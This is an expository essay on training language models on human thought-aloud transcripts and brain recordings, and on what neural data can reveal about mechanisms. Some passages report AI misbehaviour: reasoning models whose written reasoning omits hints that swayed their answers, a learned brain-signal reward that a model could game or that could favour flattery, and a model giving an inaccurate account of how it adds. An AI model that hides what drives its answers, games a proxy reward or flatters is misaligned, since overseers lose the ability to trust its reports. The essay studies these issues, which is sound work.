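The researcher records people's brains as they read, runs the same text through a language model and takes the activity of one layer, which may be a thousand numbers or more for each sentence. A regression then predicts the signal at each place in the brain:

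brain signal = w₀ + w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + error

Here the a's are the model's activity and the w's are weights chosen to fit the recordings. With more weights than sentences, the regression could fit all the noise in the data, so researchers usually penalise large weights and always test the predictions on text they left out of the fitting. The language model doesn't change, unlike in brain-tuning, where researchers adjust the model's own weights to predict the recordings.

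Brain recordings are noisy, so they differ even when the same person reads the same sentence twice. Researchers estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get, from how well repeated recordings agree or how well one person's recordings predict another's. If a quarter of the variance in a signal is reproducible, the highest possible correlation with a single recording is √0.25 = 0.5. A model that reaches 0.4 has 80 per cent of the achievable correlation, but it explains 0.16 of the variance out of a possible 0.25, which is 64 per cent. The same result therefore looks stronger when a paper reports the share of correlation rather than the share of variance.

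Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models against three sets of brain recordings in *The neural architecture of language* (2021), the study that did most to popularise the comparison. The best transformers predicted nearly all of the explainable variance in one set, brain scans of people reading short passages. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the brain's language system is built for prediction. Even untrained transformers did surprisingly well, which suggested that their design was somehow brain-like.

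Larger language models later predicted brain activity even better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used scans of three people who had listened to many hours of stories. Increasing model size from 125 million weights to 30 billion raised the correlation between predicted and measured activity by about 15 per cent, and in a few brain regions the predictions came close to the ceiling set by noise in the scans. Larger models had predicted reading times less well, however, so which model seems more human-like can depend on the human measurement used.

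Tenenbaum (2026) notes in *Language Is Not All You Need* that models as small as GPT-2 can predict responses in the brain's language regions, but he takes this as evidence that they capture the rules of language. He thinks the models fall well short on reasoning and social understanding, which people combine with language and which depend on other parts of the brain.

### High scores from simple features

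Brain signals change slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart look alike. If a researcher shuffles the sentences before dividing them into a fitting set and a test set, a test sentence's neighbours will often be in the fitting set. Any feature that identifies neighbouring sentences can then be used to predict the signal, even if it represents nothing about their content.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) tested this on the recordings used in the 2021 study. With shuffled sentences, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and it accounted for most of what those models had explained. Idan Blank co-wrote both papers.

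They then kept neighbouring sentences together in either the fitting set or the test set. On the short passages, sentence length and position in the passage explained the success of untrained models. For trained models, those two features and a fixed list of numbers for each word, with pronouns replaced by what they referred to, explained most of the score. How a model combines words in context added only a little. Hadidi and colleagues, largely the same group, again found in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025) that simple signals such as position and word rate could compete with trained models.

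The link with next-word prediction has weakened too. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, pointed out that the model layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best predict brain activity. They suggest that language models fit brain data because they contain features useful for many language tasks, whether or not the brain predicts anything.

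A noise ceiling alone therefore can't show how impressive a score is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that anyone who reads information out of a network should also report a floor, meaning the score that simple features of the input achieve without the network:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on networks trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. A probe for one internal quantity recovered 78 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling on familiar data and 82 per cent on unfamiliar data, so the networks were using what was available about equally well. The probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a failure to generalise unless one accounts for the floor rising from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling falling from 0.82 to 0.47.

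Brain scores also need to be compared with a baseline, and most published ones have no agreed baseline. The evidence so far suggests that trained language models predict some activity in the brain's language regions beyond what simple features predict, but this extra part is small for the short passages behind the most striking early claim. The long recordings of stories give more reason for confidence, though no single percentage can describe how similar a model is to a brain.

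Even a perfect score, with a proper floor and no leakage between neighbours, would not show that two systems take the same steps. Suppose a network adds as Claude does and has one lookup feature for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. Suppose also that a signal recorded from Column is 1 when it carries from the units and 0 when it doesn't. Of the 100 pairs, 45 add up to ten or more. A regression that gives those 45 features a weight of 1 and the other 55 a weight of 0 will predict Column's carry correctly on every sum, even though the network never carries. The regression works because both systems have the information that determines whether a carry is needed. To learn that only one of them carries, a researcher would have to change that information in each system and observe how the next step changes, which is routine in a network but rarely possible in a human brain.

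## Adding transcripts of thinking to the training data

People can say what they are doing while they add numbers, and recording their words is much easier than recording their brains. A transcript of somebody thinking aloud includes false starts and half-finished sums that are missing from finished written work, and a language model can learn from it as it does from other text. Whether this would make the model think more like the speaker depends on how much of their thinking the speaker puts into words.

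Yudkowsky thinks that too little of human thought gets into words. His 2022 *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, lists reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. One item says that "words only trace our real thoughts", and that what lies underneath can't go into any dataset. He concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words. He allows one exception, a system powerful enough to contain something that works out what the humans are thinking, but says this would no longer really be imitation.

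That exception covers much of what his critics have in mind. Cannell holds that, with enough data, a learner can fill in the thoughts that text omits, and such a learner would be a system that figures people out. So the two disagree less about what the learner would have to do than about whether the text contains enough clues for it to succeed. The power of current models isn't enough to settle the matter, because they also learn from reinforcement.

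### What people can report

Psychologists have long argued about what such transcripts record. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that a person's words be treated like reaction times or eye movements, as data a theory has to explain rather than a direct view of the mind. In their account, people who think aloud report what they are attending to in short-term memory.

How reliable the report is depends on what the experimenter asks for. A person can readily say a thought that is already in words, but putting a mental picture into words takes some effort. The report becomes less reliable when the experimenter asks for something the person wasn't attending to, such as the reason for a choice, because the person then has to infer an answer. This extra work may also change how they do the task. If the experimenter asks afterwards, the person may have forgotten some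 of what they thought. Practice also leaves people with less to report, because a process that has become automatic produces few intermediate results they can describe.

Ericsson and Simon's rule of thumb is that specific reports of how someone solved a problem are better evidence than general ones. Merely agreeing that they used subgoals is weak evidence, since a person could agree without remembering anything. But if they name a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the rest of their behaviour, it is hard to explain how they could have named it unless they had used it.

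Three years earlier, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had collected many cases where people could not report what influenced them. In one experiment they review, people afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sound sped up for slides announcing an electric shock but not for slides of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake did. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers did not reflect the change.

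Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by picking a plausible cause. These explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. People often have no explanation for simple acts of memory. If you ask someone their mother's maiden name and then how they came up with it, they will probably say it just came to them.

Ericsson and Simon replied that reports are inaccurate when people are asked about things they never attended to. This seems right for many of the cases, so the two papers disagree less than their reputations suggest. A person can be right about which numbers they are adding and wrong about why they chose their method. Words spoken during a task are therefore more useful as training data than explanations collected afterwards. A model trained on the explanations would learn people's theories of their own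 thinking. This is roughly how Claude came to say that it carries the 1 when adding, although it never does.

### Seventeen times twenty-four

Suppose a woman works out 17 × 24 in her head and says, "Twenty seventeens, three hundred and forty. Four seventeens, sixty-eight. Four hundred and eight." Her transcript is about as good as records of thinking get, but a good deal of her thinking is still missing from it.

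| Step | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 | Implied by what she says next |
| Rejecting another route, such as 17 × 25 − 17 | Nothing |
| Working out 20 × 17 | The result, 340 |
| Working out 4 × 17 | The result, 68 |
| Keeping 340 in mind meanwhile | Nothing |
| Adding 340 and 68 | The result, 408, but not the carry |

She might have reached 68 by adding 40 and 28, by doubling 17 twice, or by remembering it. If she was attending to the 28, a reminder to keep talking might get her to mention it. If she remembered the 68, she had no intermediate steps to report.

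Now suppose two models learn from thousands of transcripts like hers. One adds the 340 and the 68 in the transcript to get 408. The other calculates 408 directly from 17 and 24, and writes the two intermediate lines only because people usually say them. If every transcript in the training data is correct, both models can give every word the same probability, so they have the same loss.

The speakers' mistakes can distinguish the two models. If the woman accidentally says "seventy-eight" instead of "sixty-eight", she will probably finish with 418. The model that adds the numbers on the page predicts 418, while the model that ignores them predicts 408 and has a large loss. A developer who throws out every transcript with a wrong answer loses some of the best evidence about how people use their intermediate results. Even with the mistakes left in, the model that adds the two numbers may get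 to 68 in a way the woman never would.

### Two attempts to train on thoughts

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered money for a dataset of this general kind. Its Visible Thoughts Project was based on text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. MIRI wanted authors to write down the dungeon master's thoughts as well. In its sample, the player hears a shout at a magical academy. The dungeon master's thoughts are that a student called Morven has found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate's next line follows from those facts.

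MIRI planned to train a model to predict the thoughts from the story so far, and then to predict the next piece of story from both. Researchers could then change a thought and see whether the story changed to match. MIRI wanted to make models easier to understand, and didn't assume that they would come to think like authors.

Each adventure would have about 1,000 steps, with some 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million for the next hundred, and estimated that a hundred would take 20 years of authors' time. It closed the project in 2024. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had hoped to get the dataset and to find somebody who could build an organisation to produce it, but "neither hope played out", and the field had since moved on. The idea therefore went untested. The records would also have been slightly odd, since an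 author who writes 250 words of thoughts for 50 words of story is composing a second text rather than thinking aloud.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, did run the training experiment, in a simple simulated world. An agent moves around a grid of nine rooms and carries out instructions such as putting a key next to a ball. It sees only a small area in front of it, and closed doors block its view. Ordinary imitation learning trains the agent to copy a demonstrator's actions. Hu and Clune trained theirs on the demonstrator's thoughts too, such as "open red door to explore". One part of the network produced a thought, and another took that thought as an input when choosing an action. At each step, the loss was

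loss = −2 × log p(thought | instructions, views so far, earlier thoughts) − log p(action | instructions, views so far, thought)

After training on a million demonstrations, the agent that learned from thoughts as well as actions completed 96.2 per cent of new tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent for one that learned only from actions. Its advantage grew on tasks that were longer or more complicated than most in training. Extra data and a larger network don't explain much of the difference. An actions-only agent with about as many weights as the first agent and twice as many demonstrations completed 92.7 per cent, so it still failed nearly twice as often.

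But the demonstrator was a hand-written program, and Hu and Clune translated its internal states into English by fixed rules. The "thoughts" were therefore an almost complete record of the plans behind the actions, apart from some random noise added on purpose. The experiment is good evidence that such a record helps a learner, but little evidence about a record with as many gaps as the woman's multiplication. Hu and Clune hoped that later work would use videos of people talking while they play games, where the thoughts would be real but less complete, and mixed with unrelated talk such as requests to subscribe to the channel.

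At first, the researchers always gave the agent the demonstrator's correct thoughts during training. When it later had to rely on its own thoughts, it could get stuck on a wrong one, because it had never trained with wrong thoughts. In one run it started trying to pick up a blue box at step 53 and kept trying until time ran out at step 2,880. The researchers fixed this by gradually replacing the correct thoughts with the agent's own during training. A language model trained only on tidy reasoning could have the same weakness.

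### Recording people at scale

Classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants, because somebody had to transcribe and analyse every recording. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of this work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24 using basic arithmetic. Software transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the person had tried. This coding took under two hours and cost $74, whereas doing it by hand would have taken about 816 hours. The model agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

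Talking doesn't seem to have changed how people played, apart from slowing them down. They took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for a group who worked in silence. They solved 49 per cent of the problems and the silent group solved 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups found the same problems hard.

The records still have large gaps. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the task, even though a voice detector prompted people who went quiet. On problems that require division, 47 per cent of the people who failed never tried dividing, as far as their transcripts show. But a transcript would look the same if someone had silently considered dividing for a second. The maps also leave out a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here", which may be the most useful thought in the attempt.

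The collection is also tiny by the standards of language model training. The 4,947 usable attempts amount to perhaps 165 hours of recording, which is fewer than 1.5 million words even if everyone spoke quickly. A base model may train on trillions of tokens. Other sets are smaller. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded 18 people and used the recordings to develop a scheme for labelling reasoning. A small dataset can still change a model's behaviour, but it probably can't teach the model how people think about every subject.

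In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected thoughts from a more ordinary activity. While 1,058 people used a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing, they privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. One person asked for help preparing for a trip. Their notes show an anxious first-time international traveller who found the answer too generic but didn't say so outright in the next message.

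The 10,174 notes bear on Cannell's argument. Jin and colleagues found that leading models had difficulty inferring the notes from the conversation. When a model could read them, its predictions of what users did next improved by 41.7 per cent in relative terms, so the notes contained useful information that the models weren't recovering from the messages. This counts against the idea that a reader can fill in what a particular person was thinking, and less strongly against the idea that a model can learn how people generally think. Nisbett and Wilson would distrust the reasons people give in the notes for their own behaviour, but even a mistaken reason may help predict what somebody does next.

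Without special training, at least some models are poor at producing this kind of record. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, took 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems and asked GPT-4.1 to continue as a novice student would. After a student said only "Two atoms", it set out an orderly solution to the whole problem. Giving it more information about the problem made its continuations follow even more closely from what came before, whereas the students jumped about. It also greatly overestimated the students, who got about 36 per cent of steps right. Its average prediction was 69 per cent, or 83 per cent with the extra information.

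Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training text full of expert solutions. That is plausible, but as with the memory tests, the training that turns a model into an assistant may also contribute, and the instructions included little about how novices talk. The researchers recommend training a model on real transcripts.

### A model's own written reasoning

Most of the reasoning that current models write before they answer doesn't come from records of people thinking, though it looks like a transcript of thought. In an early method called STaR, a model writes out solutions, and developers train it on the ones that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning applies much the same idea on a far larger scale. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that nobody can mechanically check reasoning written in ordinary language, so researchers rarely test directly whether it is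 valid.

A model may use its written steps to reach the answer, as does the model that adds the 340 and 68 on the page. It may also calculate the answer some other way while writing them, or copy the manner of human reasoning, with its "wait" and "let me check", without benefiting from it. One can test this by changing the 68 in the model's working to 78 and letting it continue. If it answers 418, it is using the written steps. If it answers 408 without comment, it got the answer some other way. If it corrects the error, the test is inconclusive. The same model may well use its written steps on hard problems but not on easy ones, because it needs them only when a single pass through the network isn't enough. In Thought Cloning the thought was always an input to the action, but a language model doesn't have to depend on its written steps to that extent.

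Written reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the written steps were useless. People leave out such influences too, as the snake experiment showed.

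Human-like behaviour also doesn't show that a model used the steps it wrote out to reach its answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared people and models with the best possible strategy on tasks with incomplete information. Writing out reasoning made the models draw conclusions from evidence more as people do. The best models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but they were consistently worse at sampling the evidence. It remains unclear how the written reasoning relates to the computation that produces the answer.

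## Working out what neural recordings could add

People who think aloud can report only what they notice and manage to put into words. Brain recordings don't have this limit, so training a model on them may seem the most likely way to get a machine to think like a human. In the second thought experiment in *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, Max H imagines a model trained on brain scans and asks what it would have in common with one trained on text, but doesn't answer. The answer depends on how much of the brain's activity the scans capture, and on whether that part is enough to determine the rest.

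### What a recording contains that an action doesn't

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues for training general-purpose models partly on brain data and introduces a simple notation. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time. A(t) is what the person observably does, such as speaking or typing. B\*(t) is the recorded part of B(t). Every voluntary action starts in the brain, so Donoso treats A(t) as a projection of B(t), and a good enough recording would let us work out the person's words. But brain recording would be a very expensive way to get text, so the interesting part of B\*(t) is what isn't in A(t).

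If someone had recorded the brain activity of the woman who multiplied 17 by 24 aloud, the recording could in principle contain traces of what her transcript left out, such as the carry and any method she considered and dropped.

Neural recordings can rule out some mechanisms that are consistent with text. Suppose a woman adds 47 and 38 from the right and her brother adds them from the left. Both say only "eighty-five", so a model of their words has the same loss whichever order it assumes. But suppose a recording also shows which column each person is working on. A model that always gives the right-to-left order a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits on the woman's recording and 3.32 bits on her brother's. To predict both recordings well, a model has to infer which method each person uses. However, a version of Table that stored a recording beside each answer would also predict well,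 so the recordings rule out only some false models.

Donoso's example is a person choosing their next word. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, might show how much reward the person expects from a word, while activity at the front of the brain might show how reliable the alternatives seem. It is hard to infer a mental process from an active region, as Donoso acknowledges, because most regions do several jobs.

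Recordings are scarce, so Donoso would use them alongside ordinary data, mainly in the later stages of training. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", people rate a model's answers while an instrument records their brains. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) + α × B_value(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the usual reward, learned from people's ratings, for giving answer y to prompt x. B_value is a number extracted from brain regions involved in judging value, and the last term keeps the model (π) close to an earlier version of itself (π_ref). Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.6 and a brain signal of 0.2, and another has a reward of 0.5 and a brain signal of 0.6. If α is 0.5 and we ignore the last term, they score 0.7 and 0.8, so the brain signal reverses their order.

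Nobody can scan a person reading every answer a model writes during training. Donoso's solution is a second network that predicts the signal, but the model is then trained on a prediction and may find answers that score well only on that prediction. A signal that tracks reward might also favour flattery. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would reward answers that people value, regardless of how the model arrived at them.

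"Chain of thought from human brain" comes closer to the process. It proposes penalising a step of reasoning when activity in brain regions involved in control suggests that the step is unreliable. But with only one number per step, we might learn that a person had doubts but not what they were. Donoso also points out that people may reason about a hard problem for days, much longer than anyone can be scanned. The paper reports no experiments, and Donoso works for a company called Ouroboros Neurotechnologies.

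### The brain as a teacher

A more ambitious use of recordings would treat the brain as a teacher network. Gwern (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, credits this idea to the Reddit user starspawn0 and compares it to distillation. When engineers distil a large network into a small one, they can train the small network to match the large one's intermediate activity as well as its answers. Cannell called training on internet text a distillation of human minds, but that text contains only the minds' outputs.

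Training a student to match internal signals as well as answers leaves it less room to differ from its teacher than training on answers alone. If Column is the teacher and the student has to reproduce the carried 1 as well as the answer, a student that never works out the carry will get a worse score. A student could still work out the carry without using it to get the answer, like the disguised Table, which makes notes it doesn't use.

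Gwern suggests recording many people's brains while they look at the same images, then training a neural network on one person's recordings at a time. Each step would adjust the network slightly so that its activity on those images became more like that person's. An easier version uses eye tracking. A driver's gaze shows which parts of the road matter, so a network that learns to predict that gaze doesn't have to discover them from scratch.

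Whole brain emulation tries to reproduce a particular brain, neuron by neuron, with its owner's memories and habits. Gwern instead wants the general algorithm that every brain carries out in its own way. The recordings can therefore be less detailed, because they don't have to capture an individual's memories. But the approach assumes that a common algorithm exists. This seems reasonable for early vision and more doubtful for mental arithmetic, where people may use different methods and averaging them could produce one that nobody uses.

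Gwern didn't claim that the approach was competitive in 2018, and suspected that simpler methods with much more ordinary data would usually work better. But Gwern was impressed that scalp recordings could improve the classification of images or music at all.

The analogy with distillation is weakest when it comes to access. An engineer can read every value in a teacher network without noise and run the network on any input as often as they like. Brain recordings are noisy and capture only part of the brain's activity, and researchers can collect only so much data before a volunteer gets tired.

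### What the instruments pick up

Donoso rates the main recording methods as low, medium or high in several respects. Typical figures show how far apart they are.

| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood flow and oxygen | About 2 mm | A scan every 1–2 seconds, of a response that peaks about 5 seconds late | Whole brain, but no single neurons |
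| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Centimetres | About a millisecond | Large groups, mostly near the surface |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Several millimetres at best | About a millisecond | Large groups, mostly near the surface |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface (ECoG) | Voltage on the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Millimetres | About a millisecond | Groups beneath the electrodes |
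| Electrodes inside the brain | Voltage next to individual neurons | Single neurons | Under a millisecond | Up to a few thousand of about 86 billion |

A cube of cortex 2 millimetres on a side contains roughly 200,000 neurons, and fMRI gives one number for all of them. If half become more active and half less, that number may not change. The blood response that fMRI measures is also delayed. People say about two and a half words a second, so the speaker is some 12 words further on by the time the response to one word peaks. Donoso thinks EEG or MEG is the safer choice for anything that depends on single words.

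Implanted electrodes solve both problems, but only for very few neurons. A thousand recorded neurons are about one in every 86 million in a human brain. The forum post *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* proposes training AI on data from brain implants. It considers 100,000 fibres per volunteer and calls that probably too many. If each fibre picked up one neuron, they would still cover only one neuron in 860,000.

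Researchers can record EEG and fMRI together, which helps a little. Donoso also hopes to predict fMRI signals from EEG, and to use existing models to generate artificial scans. Either might make limited data more useful, because the models have learned general facts about brains from real recordings. But a scan predicted from a person's EEG can't add any information about their current thoughts that wasn't already in the EEG.

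Recordings of small animals are much more complete. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates that the best recordings with single-neuron resolution cover about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50 per cent in the worm *C. elegans*, 2 per cent in a mouse, 1 per cent in a fruit fly and almost none in a human. Many of these recordings are also too slow or too short. Ideally they would last about an hour and capture more than 40 frames a second.

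### Different circuits with the same activity

Even unlimited recordings of every neuron might not single out one mechanism, because several could produce the same activity. This is a problem of identifiability. The classic example is a small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters that drives part of the stomach in a steady rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of the connections between them. Widely different versions produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

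The result has held up in later simulations. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits selected because their cells start and stop firing in the same order, with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters still varied across more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, disputed the further conclusion that real animals' circuits vary this much. The identifiability problem requires only that such different circuits could exist, because a researcher who saw only the rhythm could not tell which one produced it.

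How much this matters depends on how finely one compares processes. The same three cells take turns in every version, so the versions all work the same way when described coarsely. A bigger worry is that a fitted model might have a different kind of mechanism, which can happen when some neurons are not recorded.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using two simulated circuits whose workings they knew. Both circuits kept a running total of an input, as a brain might when it weighs evidence. In one, called a line attractor, activity feeds back on itself just strongly enough to keep the total from fading. If a neuron's activity fades with a time constant τ, self-excitation of strength λ stretches this to τ/(1 − λ). For example, if τ is 10 milliseconds and λ is 0.99, the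 time constant becomes one second. The other circuit is a chain, in which each stage holds the signal only briefly but passes it to the next before it fades.

The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model to the recordings. Both fitted models matched the recorded activity very well, and both were line attractors. In each, the slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, far above the ratio of two that earlier work had treated as a sign of a line attractor. But the chain was not a line attractor. A long chain needs many stages, and a model with only a few units can't form one, so it can hold a memory for long only by feeding activity back.

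A circuit of two neurons shows the same error. Suppose neuron H excites neuron X with a strength w of 2, neither has any connection to itself, both have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and both receive equal random noise. A researcher records X for an unlimited time and never sees H. Applying Qian and colleagues' formula for the best-fitting model of X alone gives

inferred self-excitation = w² / (w² + 2) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

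The true value is zero. X's activity lingers because H keeps driving it, but the model reproduces this by having X excite itself, which increases X's apparent time constant to 30 milliseconds. More data wouldn't help, because the formula is already for an infinitely long recording.

Qian and colleagues found that partial recording produced no false line attractors when connections were symmetric, with any two neurons affecting each other equally strongly, but connections in real brains often run one way. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also warns that reproducing neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has captured the dynamics behind it. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) finds that even for one simulated neuron, recovering the hidden states doesn't establish that a model has the right mechanism.

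A model that predicts scans therefore still has to infer the activity that the scans don't capture. Neuron H is in some definite state at each moment, and X responds to it. A model given only X's activity has to infer what H is probably doing, as a reader of the farmer's diary has to infer the frost. Text leaves nearly all of the thinking hidden, while scans leave hidden every neuron that the instrument missed or blurred together with its neighbours. At best, the model can have an accurate belief state about those neurons, and it may compute that belief by steps that no brain takes.

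Scans also record activity that has little to do with thinking. Activity in the visual areas depends on what the person is about to see, so predicting it perfectly would require information about the person's surroundings as well as their brain. A whole-brain scan at 2-millimetre resolution contains about 150,000 numbers and takes two seconds, during which a speaker says about five words. Unless developers filtered the scans carefully, a model could lower its loss a great deal by learning about breathing, blood vessels and head movements.

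### What would narrow the choice

Recording more neurons addresses the problem directly. In the simplest case Qian and colleagues analysed, a model given a long enough recording of every neuron recovers all the true connections. It is unclear how many neurons are enough in general. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that a reconstruction from a very sparse sample of neurons can be far from the truth even if the researcher already knows the equations the circuit follows.

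A wiring diagram can make up for many missing recordings. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave a student network the same connections as a simulated teacher network, but not the other properties of its neurons and synapses. The wiring alone was often not enough to reproduce the teacher's activity. When the student was also trained on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could match the teacher's activity, including in neurons that had not been recorded. According to the summary of a talk by Beiran on the seminar site World Wide (2024), the theory can also be used to identify which neurons are most worth recording.

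This doesn't contradict Qian and colleagues, whose models had few recordings and no wiring. In the two-neuron example, a diagram that showed a connection from H to X and none from X to itself would rule out the false explanation. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated zebrafish. An unconstrained model largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another and relied on false feedback within the second group. The researchers then gave a model information about which neurons in the two groups were connected, but not how strongly. That model recovered the pattern of strengths and which connections were excitatory or inhibitory.

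Evidence from a real animal supports the same conclusion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that a model needed both the fly's detailed wiring and training on a visual task to predict neural activity well. With the true wiring but random values for everything else, the model correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark, but did poorly at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. Its predictions were poor when it was given only which types of cell connect to which.

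Perturbing a circuit, by heating it or stimulating some of its neurons, can separate mechanisms that look identical when left alone. Crab circuits with nearly the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures, according to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*. In the two-neuron example, a researcher could give X a brief jolt of current. The effect would fade over 30 milliseconds if X excited itself, but it actually fades over 10. Perturbations also provide the kind of evidence needed to test the fourth criterion, the same causal organisation.

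Researchers can do some of this in people, because patients awaiting surgery for epilepsy sometimes have electrodes in their brains. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) uses such recordings. It also gives conditions under which stimulation lets researchers recover a system's hidden states up to an affine transformation, meaning that the axes may be stretched, rotated or shifted. That leaves far less freedom than Anderson's proof, which allows any one-to-one translation between two formats. Stimulation swamps the electrodes at the stimulated site, so the researchers had to discard those channels and couldn't observe brain activity there.

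Restricting the model's design can also help. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found very different solutions among networks that performed equally well. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike, while penalties that simplified their structure reduced the differences. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that networks with biological constraints were better than standard ones at predicting the effects of using light to alter neurons' activity.

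All of these methods are easier to apply to a model of a circuit than to a language model trained on scans. A transformer's units don't correspond to neurons, so a wiring diagram can't be mapped onto them, and nobody has a complete diagram of a human brain. Schons counts complete maps from nine worms and two fruit flies. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't reproduce most of its behaviour, which is a reason not to expect too much from wiring. For people, the realistic additions are probably better recordings, occasional stimulation, and limits on memory or connections based on what anatomists and psychologists already know. These could make a model's process more like ours in some respects, though it would take separate tests to show which ones.

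### Human minds as a safety proposal

Some researchers want models to think like people because they hope this would make AI safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and that they cope well with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and can cooperate. If these strengths come from the way the brain works, training a model on brain data might give it some of them. The paper lists this idea under two headings: getting a system to do what people mean, and keeping it reliable when conditions change.

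*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* goes further and proposes a low-fidelity way to create emulated minds ("ems") without simulating a brain from first principles. Developers would implant electrodes in volunteers chosen for their kindness, build a network roughly in the shape of a human brain, and train it to imitate the recorded activity. According to the post, if the resulting models behaved like the volunteers, they would be aligned "because they're basically copies".

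The word "basically" is doubtful. Suppose Qian and colleagues' chain has 100 stages of 10 milliseconds each, so that it holds a memory for about a second. A line attractor fitted to half-second trials would match the chain closely, but would hold the memory long after the chain had lost it. The difference would show only in trials longer than those in the data. A copied mind could have similar faults in its patience or sympathy and still pass every test that resembled its training. The safety argument, however, depends on the copy being trustworthy in situations the volunteers never faced.

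*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* concedes that a damaged copy might lose its empathy or its sanity. Even slight damage might be enough. A few drinks or two nights without sleep can change a person's judgement while barely changing the brain's wiring, so a copy could go wrong because of chemistry that the electrodes didn't measure. The post also allows that its first models might lack long-term memory and the ability to learn, which would make them poor candidates for positions of authority.

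A perfect copy wouldn't guarantee safety either, since people aren't reliably safe. Mineault and colleagues cite war, prejudice and how easily people can be manipulated, and note that even identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying selected traits, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This is sensible, but it loses the main advantage of the simpler plan, which didn't require anyone to understand what makes a kind person kind. Researchers would now have to find the right traits in the recordings and show that they still work in a system without the rest of the brain.

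The data themselves pose dangers. According to the forum post, detailed recordings could reveal how the brain learns, and somebody might then scale up that learning process without copying human kindness. Donoso warns that brain data can precede a person's decisions and might predict them, and calls for strong protection of freedom of thought.

Timing is another problem. Schons expects that, if present trends continue, reliable recording of a whole mouse brain won't be possible until late this century, if at all. Any brain-trained model useful for AI safety in the next few years will therefore have to be trained on coarse or sparse recordings, which leave the most room for the model to learn a wrong mechanism.

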